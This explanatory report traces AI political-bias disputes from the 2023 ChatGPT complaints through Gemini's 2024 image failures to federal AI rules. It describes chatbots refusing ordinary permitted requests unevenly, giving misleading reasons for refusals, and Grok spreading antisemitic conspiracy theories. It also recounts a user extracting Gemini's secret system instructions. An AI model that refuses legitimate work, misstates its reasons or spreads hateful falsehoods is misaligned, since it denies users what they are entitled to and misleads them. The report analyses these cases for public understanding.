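# From the 2024 Gemini image controversy to the 2025 "woke AI" executive order

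## The 2023 complaints about ChatGPT's politics and Musk's "TruthGPT"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", on 23 July 2025. It requires US federal agencies to buy only large language models (LLMs) that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. LLMs learn from very large amounts of text to answer users' prompts in natural language. The order reflects a worry that developers had tilted these models toward the political left.

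That worry became a public argument in the winter of 2022–23, just after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Whether the early complaints were fair depends a good deal on how a chatbot comes to answer the way it does.

### Where a political slant can enter

On 16 February 2023, during the row, OpenAI published *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, which describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text that includes parts of the internet. It picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, but also some of the biases in the text. Fine-tuning then shapes how the model answers. Human reviewers follow OpenAI's guidelines to rate possible outputs for a range of example requests, and the model generalises from their ratings to requests nobody foresaw. Some guidelines are narrow, such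 as not completing requests for illegal content, while others are as loose as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI compared the process to training a dog. Because the model learns in this way, it could end up treating Donald Trump differently without anyone at the company writing a rule about him.

Developers can also influence a model through the system prompt, the standing instructions that they give it and that the user usually does not see. Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, reports in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that system prompts can noticeably change how even-handed a model is.

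A slant can enter at any of these points, including through the training text. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training sets of three open models and used other LLMs to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 percent of the pre-training documents had a political leaning. Among those, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The classifier missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones, so it probably did not create the gap. Across eight policy issues, the models' stances correlated strongly with those in the data (r = 0.88), and most models already showed those stances before fine-tuning. OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training data, so these findings are evidence about ChatGPT only by analogy.

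Fine-tuning can add to the tilt through the guidelines, the choice of example requests, or the reviewers' own views. In 2023, OpenAI called the make-up of its reviewer pool a potential source of bias and promised to share aggregate figures about it. Ceron and colleagues could examine the fine-tuning data of only one model. In its first set of examples, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than six to one, a much higher ratio than in the raw text.

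The system prompt can shift a model's political slant in either direction. *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025) describes an experiment in which 10,007 Americans judged anonymised answers from 24 models. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the leftward slant they perceived, most among Republicans.

### The paired requests

In January 2023 Nate Hochman, a staff writer at the conservative American magazine National Review, published ChatGPT's responses to a series of his requests in *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. When Hochman asked for a story in which Trump beats Joe Biden in the 2020 election, ChatGPT responded with a banner reading "False Election Narrative Prohibited" and explained that this had not happened. Hochman then asked for a story in which Hillary Clinton beats Trump, and ChatGPT wrote one, although that had not happened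 either. ChatGPT also refused to write a story about how Biden is corrupt, on the grounds that he is "a public figure", but the same request about Trump produced a detailed account of Trump using office for political gain.

ChatGPT also would not write about harmful side effects of the coronavirus vaccine. It did write at length about voter suppression costing the Democrat Stacey Abrams the 2018 election for governor of Georgia, a claim Hochman regarded as widely discredited. Hochman accused ChatGPT of a double standard without arguing that the rejected claims were true, and said outright that some were not.

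Social media users soon posted their own examples. Fortune (2023) reported that in February ChatGPT refused a request for a poem praising Trump but wrote one praising Biden. A USA Today article, *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?*, quotes the poem's description of Biden as "a leader with a heart so true". According to The Daily Beast's *Why ‘Woke’ Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*, a journalist at the conservative Washington Free Beacon posted that ChatGPT had answered that it was never morally permissible to utter a racial slur, even if doing so would stop a nuclear bomb and save millions of people. The 2025 order includes a later version of this scenario, with misgendering in place of the slur, as Gizmodo's *Can ‘MechaHitler’ Pass Trump’s Anti-Woke AI Test?* points out.

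A paired request keeps the wording fixed and changes only a name, so the topic and phrasing cannot explain a difference in the answers. The corruption pair nearly meets this standard, but the election pair does not. In January 2023, a great many people believed the false claim that Trump had won in 2020, whereas no comparable movement held that Clinton had won in 2016. A model trained to avoid election misinformation could have treated the two requests differently without regard to party. The Abrams story is harder to explain this way, because it also involved a disputed claim about the integrity of a real election. The bomb question was not paired with another request. It shows that training against slurs had produced a rule that applied regardless of the consequences, which is a defect but not obviously a partisan one.

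A single screenshot shows much less, because the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, earlier turns in the conversation affect later ones, and people post the striking results and not the dull ones. Arthur Holland Michel of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs made roughly this point in Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’*, calling the examples "anecdotal". Some critics went further and accused Hochman of faking screenshots.

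Repeating the tests helps with that problem, and researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, did repeat one. They confirmed the poem asymmetry in mid-April 2023, but when they tried again in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem. They could not tell which stage of training had caused the asymmetry or how often ordinary users encountered anything like it.

### "Bugs, not features"

In its February post, OpenAI accepted that in many cases users' concerns had "been valid" and had exposed real limitations. It said it had instructed reviewers in its guidelines not to favour any political group, and that biases that emerged anyway "are bugs, not features". The company published part of those guidelines, promised reviewers clearer instructions on controversial figures, and said it was working on ways for users to adjust the chatbot's behaviour. Sam Altman, the chief executive, admitted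 to "shortcomings around bias" and warned that a more neutral default would take time.

This defends OpenAI's intentions, but the effect remains. It is also plausible, given how loosely fine-tuning works. A company that uses a limited set of examples to train a model to avoid hateful and false content should expect it to avoid related subjects too. Jake Denton of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, came close to what OpenAI was conceding when he told USA Today that no AI software could be politically neutral, but that OpenAI had "overcorrected".

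A different objection came from people who had worked on AI bias for years. By "bias" they meant what policy documents came to call algorithmic discrimination, in which an automated system treats people worse, without justification, because of their race, sex or another protected trait. Facial recognition software had flagged innocent Black men to the police. The content filters that conservatives mocked existed because unfiltered models repeated the racism in their training text, and people in the field remembered Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had turned racist in 2016. Vice argued that conservatives had ignored all this to complain about drag queens, and Michel feared the new dispute would distract from harms to people who had already suffered many.

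A system can both discriminate against minorities and lean left, so the point about priorities, though fair, does not answer Hochman. In National Review, Hochman replied that Vice had mocked the accusation and then more or less admitted it, but agreed that such systems cannot be neutral about values and wanted a "serious, open, and democratic discussion" about which values went into them. Hochman's example contrasted ChatGPT's flat statement that transgender women are women with a 2022 Pew poll in which 60 percent of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether a person is a man or a woman.

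Os Keyes, a University of Washington researcher whom Vice quoted on the other side, also held that building anything involves political choices. The two disagreed about who should make those choices. A poll might be one way to set a default, but it can't establish a fact, and that difference is a problem for the later demand that models be both truthful and neutral.

### From anecdotes to measurement

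Academics had begun measuring ChatGPT's political leanings before most of the screenshots appeared. In January 2023 Hartmann and colleagues, at universities in Munich and Hamburg, posted a paper that found ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian" orientation. According to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a review of such tests, the researchers typed statements from the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, into ChatGPT by hand and allowed it four replies, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". ChatGPT scored about −7 on the economic axis and −5 on the social axis, on scales from −10 to 10 where negative numbers mean left and libertarian respectively. The researchers then repeated the test with the order reversed, the statements negated, and a Spanish translation.

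The number is out of date because the model was GPT-3.5. The method is dated too, since few people ask a chatbot multiple-choice questions, and results of this kind can be brittle. Later in 2023, Motoki et al. (2023) reported a "strong systematic bias" toward the Democrats in the US, Lula in Brazil and Labour in the UK. AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* relayed a damaging check on that work, in which ChatGPT's own answers agreed with Republicans most of the time when the question about the average Republican came before the one about the average Democrat.

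The companies now run their own tests on open-ended answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. One of OpenAI's own models graded the answers for faults such as covering only one side or stating a political opinion as the tested model's own. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models scored 0.138 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower. Heavily charged liberal prompts led to more biased answers than conservative ones did. OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, in large part because people rarely ask about politics.

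Anthropic's test, published a month later, was a more rigorous version of the National Review exercise. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with the two requests in each pair written from opposite political sides. Writing a story was one of the tasks. Claude graded the responses, which invites suspicion, but GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92 percent of the time. Some models ran with their system prompts and others without, so small differences between models mean little.

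The Washington Post published a blunter test in June 2026, putting political questions to six chatbots and counting how many answers contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the figures, which are very different from Anthropic's.

| Developer | Even-handedness, late 2025 (Anthropic) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments, mid-2026 (Washington Post, via The Decoder) |
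|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 89% (GPT-5) | 80% (GPT-5.5) |
| Google | 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 94% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 43% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| xAI | 96% (Grok 4) | 40% (Grok 4.3) |
| Meta | 66% (Llama 4 Maverick) | not tested |
| DeepSeek | not tested | 70% (V4 Pro) |
| Gab | not tested | 50% (Arya) |

The two tests used different model versions, but most of the gap between their results probably comes from the questions. Anthropic measured whether a model argues equally well for either side when a user requests it, while the Post measured which views a model gives when no side is requested. A model can argue well for both sides and still favor one in its own answers, so both sets of numbers may be right. The Post's numbers are less reliable, because it capped answers at 30 words, which leaves little room for a second side, and because some of its labels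 are odd. For example, one question was whether the US should use its military to conquer new territory, and many conservatives would say no.

Better evidence comes from asking people who disagree politically to rate the answers. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 7,434 Americans gave their positions on 20 contested issues and then rated answers without knowing which model had written them. The default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama, but not Grok, won more approval on average from the liberal side. Deliberately balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side, brought the average gap in approval below 5 percent and reduced approval from either side only slightly. The conservatives who complained in early 2023 were right about the direction of the lean, even if much of their evidence was poor. Estimates of its size still depend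 heavily on the test.

### Musk's diagnosis

Elon Musk blamed ChatGPT's political lean on its training. He had co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018, and become its most prominent critic by the end of 2022. That December, when a Twitter user asked Altman to turn off GPT's "woke settings", Musk replied that training AI "to be woke—in other words, lie" was "deadly". TIME's *Elon Musk Is Bringing the Culture Wars to AI* gives the date of the post, and Vice's *‘Just Another Hype Cycle’* reports the exchange around it. Musk also called the answer about the slur and the bomb "concerning".

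On 17 February 2023, the day after OpenAI's explanation appeared, Musk posted "What we need is TruthGPT", as quoted in gHacks' *Elon Musk's latest project*. Reports that he was recruiting researchers appeared at the end of the month, as did a meme in which "Based AI" chases off "Woke AI" ("based" is online slang for unafraid of controversy, and by then was mostly right-wing). A Nevada filing shows that Musk formed X.AI Corp. on 9 March. He discussed the plan on national television on 17 April, in a Fox News interview with Tucker Carlson. *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, reports his worry that ChatGPT "is being trained to be politically correct" and his promise of a "maximum truth-seeking AI". The company, xAI, released its chatbot, Grok, that November.

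Musk argued that an AI that cares about understanding the universe would be safer because it would be unlikely to wipe out humans, who are an interesting part of the universe. His political argument was that developers train models to be politically correct and that political correctness requires saying false things, so a model without that training would be more truthful.

TIME objected that Musk's argument conflates two separate problems. LLMs do state falsehoods with confidence, but that has little to do with efforts to make them less racist and sexist. Most of the outputs that angered conservatives were refusals rather than lies. Musk's argument does apply somewhat to the reasons ChatGPT gave for refusing. It declined the corruption story on the ground that Biden was a public figure, but that cannot have been the true reason, since Trump was one too. Even Musk's recruit Igor Babuschkin,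 a former DeepMind researcher, described the project's aim as better reasoning and "factualness" rather than fewer restraints.

### Grok as a test case

Early Grok leaned left although it came from a company hostile to trained restraint, which suggests that such restraint was not the main source of chatbots' lean. *How Chatbots became Political*, which reports tests by the researcher David Rozado, places Grok's "fun mode" among mainstream Democrats, to the left of the median model. Ceron and colleagues' data suggest that easing off the later stages of training exposes a lean already present in the pre-training text. The Decoder's similar explanation is that Grok probably learned from the same data as its rivals, or even from their outputs.

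In July 2025, the month of the executive order, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and pushing antisemitic conspiracy theories. Gizmodo noted that it won a deal with the Defense Department that same month. The Decoder blames xAI for deliberately neglecting safety guidelines and users for egging the chatbot on. This was a single episode rather than a controlled experiment, and Grok had its own training and instructions, so it doesn't show how a raw model behaves. It still counts somewhat against the theory that less restraint makes a chatbot more truthful. Other companies trained in restraint partly to keep out falsehoods like these conspiracy theories, and Grok became less truthful with less of it.

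Brookings tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had since changed much as politics in Washington shifted. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found Grok conservative on security and national strength but liberal on social justice. These positions largely cancel out, so its average can look misleadingly moderate. In the Post's test, Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any other model did, though it still gave left-leaning answers more often. On trans rights, it argued only the right-leaning side, which is also Musk's publicly stated position. The Decoder takes the match as a sign that somebody at xAI intervened on that topic.

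## What went wrong with Google Gemini's images in February 2024

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini began posting images it had generated that anyone could see were wrong. The complaints of 2023 had been about text, and most of them depended on comparing two answers.

### From launch to pause

Google announced image generation for its Bard chatbot, which it soon renamed Gemini, on 1 February 2024 in *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). By 20 February, the chatbot's mistakes were spreading on X. A viral post showed the Founding Fathers of the United States with a Black man among them. *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, by Zoe Kleinman of the BBC, describes another set of pictures that showed German soldiers of the Second World War, including a Black man and an Asian woman. Users also got Black popes, female popes and non-white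 Vikings. When they asked for white people, Gemini often refused.

Google's communications team responded on Wednesday 21 February that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Jack Krawczyk, a senior director for Gemini, added that it would keep producing varied people for open-ended requests and that Google would adjust it for historical ones. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) quotes both statements. It also describes a cartoon Musk posted that night, which showed xAI on a path to "Maximum truth-seeking" and OpenAI and Gemini on a path to "Woke Racist".

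On February 22, Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, published the company's explanation the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

Over the following weekend, the argument moved on to Gemini's written answers. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, addressed both in a 27 February memo to staff, quoted in NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. He wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and called that "completely unacceptable". On 2 March, co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience in San Francisco that Google had "definitely messed up" on the images, mostly because it hadn't tested thoroughly.

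Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in Barcelona that a "well-intended feature" had been applied "too bluntly" and that he expected images of people back within a couple of weeks, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024). Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Kleinman that this timeline was "a bit presumptuous" because nobody agrees on what the outputs should be. Six months later, on 28 August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return with a new image model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying users and in English.

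### The problem Google was trying to fix

An image generator learns from a huge collection of pictures and tends to return the most common version of whatever a user requests. In *Rendering misrepresentation*, Baum and Villasenor (2024) tested this by asking OpenAI's DALL·E 3 for "a successful person" 20 times. All 20 images showed what looked like a young white man in business clothes. The test was small and covered only one phrase, but a generator that drew such men half the time would produce 20 in a row in only about one in a million sets of 20.

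Prompts about poverty could produce the opposite stereotype. The Guardian's *'We definitely messed up'* (2024) cites a Washington Post investigation of another image generator, Stable Diffusion. When prompted for "a person at social services", it overwhelmingly drew people with darker skin, although 63 percent of American food-stamp recipients were white.

OpenAI had tried to correct this kind of skew in July 2022. Its announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, describes a technique applied when a prompt mentioned a person, such as a "firefighter", without specifying race or gender. In OpenAI's own evaluation, users became 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The announcement didn't explain how the technique worked, but Ars Technica reports that the system added words such as "Black", "female" or "Asian" to the prompt without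 showing them to the user. Automatically editing a request before it reaches the image generator is called prompt rewriting.

Rewriting prompts can easily do too little. When Baum and Villasenor typed "a group of rich people", DALL·E 3 expanded the phrase into a paragraph about "a diverse group", and slightly fewer than half of the 20 images showed some range of skin tones. When they typed just "rich people", the expanded prompt did not mention diversity and the images showed little of it. The expanded prompts for "a successful person" specified details such as a tailored suit and a luxury watch but left out race, sex and age, so the image model must have supplied those itself. A developer who widens the rule to cover such cases risks also applying it to requests where a diverse range of people is wrong.

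### How a portrait of the Founding Fathers probably went wrong

Suppose a user asks Gemini for "a portrait of the Founding Fathers". The likely sequence is this:

1. Gemini's language model recognises that the user wants a picture and prepares a longer prompt. Such expansion is routine and has nothing to do with race in itself. In Baum and Villasenor's test, DALL·E 3 turned "generate a banana" into a description of the fruit's curve, colour and texture against a white background.
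2. Hidden instructions require the language model to add ethnicity and gender terms where the user gave none. "Founding Fathers" contains no word for ethnicity, so the model adds some. The prompt might now describe a South Asian man, a Black man and a white woman in eighteenth-century dress.
3. Imagen 2, the image model, draws the people in the longer prompt.
4. Gemini shows the user the picture and keeps the rewritten prompt hidden.

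The mistake happens in the second step. Anyone who knows American history knows that the Founding Fathers were white men, but the phrase "Founding Fathers" doesn't contain a word like "white". A rule that only checks for explicit terms will therefore treat it just like "firefighter".

Google has confirmed part of this account. Raghavan wrote that the feature was built on Imagen 2, and that Google had tuned it so that a request for, say, football players would produce images of a range of people. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Over time the model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests. Raghavan did not mention hidden rewriting in the post, and "tuning" could equally refer to further training of the image model.

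The evidence that Gemini rewrote users' prompts comes from outside the company or from anonymous insiders. Conor Grogan, a crypto investor, got Gemini to output what looked like its hidden instructions. According to the Guardian, these were to "explicitly specify different genders and ethnicities terms if I forgot to do so", to represent all groups equally, and to keep the guidelines secret. The Guardian notes that Gemini could have made this text up, but the text resembles instructions that users had extracted from DALL·E, and such instructions would produce the pictures that people were seeing. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* reproduces one user's results for the "King of England": a middle-aged white man, an illustration of King Charles III, a young Black woman and a young Asian man. One would expect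 this variety if each picture had its own inserted description.

Mike Solana, who interviewed Google employees for *Google's Culture of Fear* in the online publication Pirate Wires, gives the most detailed account. He reports that Gemini passed requests for pictures to a smaller language model that only rewrote them. Google had fine-tuned that model on examples from a third model, which worked from a diversity "preamble" several pages long. "Show me an auto mechanic" would become a series of requests for an Asian mechanic, an African American woman holding a wrench, a Native American mechanic in a hard hat, and so on. If this is right, Raghavan's "tuning" and the users' "rewriting" describe the same system, since Google tuned the model that did the rewriting. Grogan's few lines are clearly not the long preamble, so either the two come from different parts of the system or one account is wrong.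 Gemini very likely rewrote prompts in some such way, but the evidence for the details is thinner.

### The refusals

Prompt rewriting does not explain why Gemini refused requests for images of white people, because those requests already specified an ethnicity. Raghavan agreed that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that.

Fox News Digital tested four chatbots for these refusals, changing only the racial group (white, Black, Asian or Hispanic) in each request. The requests were therefore properly paired, unlike some of the 2023 examples. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* reports the results, and the table shows those for requests about white people.

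| Request about white people | Gemini | Meta AI | Microsoft Copilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of a person | Refused, as for every group | Refused, but drew the other groups | Drew one | Drew one |
| Picture of a family | Refused, but drew the other groups | Drew one | Drew one | Drew one |
| Achievements, in words | Listed people, half of them not white | Refused, as for every group | Answered | Answered |
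| Images celebrating diversity and achievements | Did not produce them | Produced them | Did not produce them | Gave a picture without people |
| Significant people in American history | Listed white and Black Americans | Refused, but answered for the other groups | Answered | Answered |

The request to celebrate a group's "diversity and achievements" later became the best known. Gemini replied that it was "hesitant" to do this for white people because the media had historically favoured them, and then offered pictures of Black, Native, Asian and Hispanic Americans and of "LGBTQ+ individuals". Copilot replied that the prompt for white people was too vague, although it had accepted the same wording for the other groups. ChatGPT drew planets, books, cameras and a large DNA helix, whereas for the other groups it had drawn people playing music, writing and doing science.

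Raghavan's explanation, that Gemini was too cautious, accounts for only part of this. General caution about race would have led Gemini to refuse all four requests for families, but it refused only one. The refusal cited a policy against images that could spread stereotypes or serve as deepfakes, which would have applied equally to the three families it drew. A model can learn this kind of uneven caution without anyone intending it, for instance if training against racist content leads it to associate phrases like "white people" with content it should refuse. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group, but he did not explain why it refused some requests and not others.

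Fox News Digital's tests have weaknesses. It retried some requests but did not publish how often each answer came up. The phrase about diversity and achievements came from Gemini, which had offered such images for every group except white people. The phrase is an odd request to make about white people, and its wording is probably why Copilot and ChatGPT failed on it after drawing a white person and a white family without difficulty. Gemini's and Meta AI's problems went beyond the wording. Meta AI produced the celebratory images but declined to list significant white Americans, saying that whiteness is "a social construct".

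### The same error at Meta

About two weeks after Google's pause, Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* reported that Meta's Imagine tool was still making similar historical errors, including Black popes and diverse groups of Founding Fathers. The prompt "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women. "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms. This last error was about the present, so an exception for historical subjects alone would not have fixed it.

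Imagine ran on Meta's own image model, Emu, which Meta had trained on public Facebook and Instagram pictures. Ars Technica had noticed signs the previous December that the tool was inserting diversity terms. Google and Meta used separate image models but had nearly the same failure, probably because both had used the same crude remedy for the same skew. OpenAI had also gotten awkward results in 2022, but according to Ars Technica, it had since refined its instructions until they mostly avoided the problem.

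### Caitlyn Jenner and the nuclear apocalypse

On 24 February an X user posted Gemini's answer to the question of whether it would be okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The answer, as reproduced in the conservative magazine The New American, began with "No". Jenner replied that she would be fine with being misgendered in that case. Musk called Gemini's answer "extremely alarming" because Google would build Gemini into all its products, and he doubted that Google could fix the problem without firing the people responsible.

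Musk's own chatbot, Grok, gave nearly the same answer. The Daily Dot (2024) reported that when the security researcher Robert Graham asked Grok the question, it said that one should not misgender Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason". Other users got longer and more nuanced replies, but at least one reply still ended by ruling out misgendering "even in the face of global catastrophe".

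The scenario was a variant of the 2023 question about a racial slur and a nuclear bomb, and the answer had the same defect. The answer came from Gemini's text model, so Imagen 2 and prompt rewriting were not involved. It is weak evidence about Google's politics, because Grok gave the same answer. Grok may have picked it up from a rival. The Daily Dot noted that Grok had already told some users to contact OpenAI, as if it had learned from ChatGPT's answers.

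Other text answers were harder to excuse. When asked whether libertarians or Stalin had done more harm, Gemini answered that it was difficult to say. When NPR later asked the same question, Gemini described Stalin's responsibility for millions of deaths. The first answer was an example of false balance, which a demand for neutrality would not prevent.

### Google's values or Google's testing

Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, at first accused Google of timidly rewriting history for fear of bad press. After Gemini's text answers spread, he blamed the company's culture and argued that Google should remove employees with a political agenda and the managers who had indulged them, up to and including Pichai. Thompson quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who argued that drawing Vikings or hockey players "is the base case, not an edge case", and that Gemini was behaving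 as instructed. In *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024), former employees similarly blamed a culture that put diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) above excellence. Their accounts describe the atmosphere at Google but do not establish who approved this feature or what those people knew.

Solana's sources come closer to that. They said the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before launch, and one person close to the safety system said that "probably half of our engineering hours" went into it. The sources are anonymous and Solana is openly hostile to DEI, but the technical detail fits what users saw. Even Solana concluded that ideology was a symptom and that the larger problem was that nobody was in charge.

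From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* made the strongest claim, that Google's technical paper on Gemini proved deliberate anti-white bias. Its "smoking gun" was a dataset about stereotypes. But the passage it quotes discusses accuracy scores and better ways "to measure bias", which suggests that Google used the data to test the model, not to train it. Google's interest in stereotypes does not show that it intended to remove white people from history.

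Brin's explanation that Google tested Gemini poorly also has support from outside experts. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, told the Guardian that competition with OpenAI had led Google to release Gemini before evaluating it fully. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, said in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that the problem was solvable but that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to solve it in the time available. But Brin also said that Google still did not know why its model "leans left in many cases", and that any text model, including Grok, would give answers that "feel far left" if people tested it deeply enough (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*).

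Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarises a WIRED investigation in which former employees described testing an unfiltered version of the image generator before release. They found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time and urged the product team to block images of people altogether. The serious faults they reported were racist stereotypes rather than images of Black popes.

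Margaret Mitchell, who founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI team before the company fired her, argued in TIME that this happened because Google had skipped an essential part of ethics work, which is to list a product's foreseeable uses and plan for each. Requests for historical scenes are an obvious example. She rejected the charge that ethics work itself had caused the failure. She also thought Google had foreseen the opposite error, because a pro-white bias was "an easily foreseeable PR nightmare" for a company with an embarrassing record on race.

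The view that the two explanations overlap fits the evidence best. Google wanted its images to show varied people by default and has never denied it, so values did shape the product. They probably also shaped which mistakes the company looked for. But there is no good evidence that anyone at Google wanted Black Nazis or a female pope, and the speed of the pause and Meta's matching errors suggest that nobody did. The main open question is whether the warning that Solana reports reached people who could have delayed the launch. If it did, they knew about the fault and accepted it, and "not thorough testing" understates the problem. Google's test results and launch reviews could settle the question, but the company has not published them.

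Google's fixes addressed both explanations. When Google restored Gemini's ability to generate images of people in August, it cited better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. In public guidelines for Gemini, Google also said that the chatbot should focus on what users request and that its responses should not "make assumptions about your intent or pass judgment on your point of view".

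## Biden's rules on algorithmic bias and their repeal

Some Republicans partly blamed outputs like Gemini's on the Biden administration, which had been writing rules about AI and bias since 2023. President Trump began repealing those rules on the first day of his second term. The rules mostly addressed a different kind of bias from the one Gemini's critics had in mind.

### Two meanings of bias

Algorithmic discrimination concerns how a system treats people. A benefits agency's software would discriminate if it flagged honest claims from Black applicants as fraud more often than honest claims from white applicants. Ideological bias is a political or social slant in a model's text or images, as when ChatGPT wrote a poem praising Joe Biden but would not write one praising Trump.

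Discrimination and political slant need different tests, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. An auditor can look for discrimination by counting a system's errors for each group, but testing for slant requires judging the content of the answers.

Google was trying to avoid stereotypes in Gemini's images, a concern that came from research on discrimination, but critics saw its remedy as ideology. Gemini's refusal to draw a white family was unequal treatment by race, but no one was denied a job, loan or benefit because of it.

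### What the Biden rules required

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It gave over 50 federal bodies more than 100 tasks (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024, *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*). Equity and civil rights was one of its eight guiding principles. In the order, Biden promised not to tolerate AI that would "disadvantage those who are already too often denied equal opportunity and justice", and said AI had deepened discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare (White House, 2023, *Executive Order 14110*).

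A later part of the order assigned tasks based on this principle, almost all of them concerning decisions about people. The attorney general had to report on AI in criminal justice, from sentencing to police surveillance. The health department had to publish a plan on states' use of automated systems in public benefits, covering unjust denials and appeals to human reviewers. The Department of Labor had to write guidance for federal contractors that use AI in hiring. The order also required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to set minimum practices for agencies' own use of AI.

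OMB published those practices on 28 March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-24-10. It defines rights-impacting AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for a decision or action" that significantly affects a particular person's or organisation's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to important services.

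M-24-10 presumed that AI used for benefits eligibility decisions or fraud detection was rights-impacting. This would have included software that screened disability claims for likely fraud. Only an agency's chief AI officer could decide otherwise, after a written assessment of the particular system.

The agency would begin with an impact assessment describing the software's purpose, its expected benefit, such as shorter waits or lower costs, how it could fail, and whom that would affect most. The agency would also have to document where the data came from and how well they represented the people who make claims. It would have to record any protected traits in the data, such as race or age, and was supposed to check for proxies, such as ZIP codes, which can indicate race even without a race column. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency was not supposed to use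 the software.

Next, the agency would test the software in realistic conditions and compare its performance across demographic groups. If the software flagged 2 percent of honest claims from white applicants and 6 percent of those from Black applicants, its overall accuracy could still be high, because it would handle most claims from both groups correctly. The agency would have to reduce the gap if it led to unlawful discrimination or "harmful bias", or if it decreased equity, perhaps by retraining the software on better data or removing a proxy. Officials who had not helped to develop the system would review the results. The agency would also have to consult affected communities, though not the people it was investigating for fraud.

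Once the software was in use, the agency would have to keep checking for discrimination and review the system at least once a year. If the software contributed to the denial of a claim, the agency was supposed to send the claimant a notice with a way to contact it and, where applicable, information about the right to appeal. A person would then reconsider the case where practicable. M-24-10 also let people choose a human decision-maker over the AI in many cases, but not where the AI only looked for fraud, so this claimant could not opt out. If the agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the software for its decisions.

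M-24-10 gave agencies until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using noncompliant AI systems, although OMB could grant extensions of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The requirements were strict, but much of their effect depended on how willing officials were to rule against their own agencies' projects.

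### Whether the rules produced outputs like Gemini's

M-24-10 cannot have caused Gemini's images, because Google paused the feature five weeks before OMB issued the final memorandum. The draft is a more plausible influence. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) dates it to 1 November 2023, three months before Gemini could generate images, and Executive Order 14110 was issued two days before the draft. But OpenAI had begun diversifying DALL·E's images in July 2022, more than a year before either document, so image companies already had their own reasons to want more diverse output.

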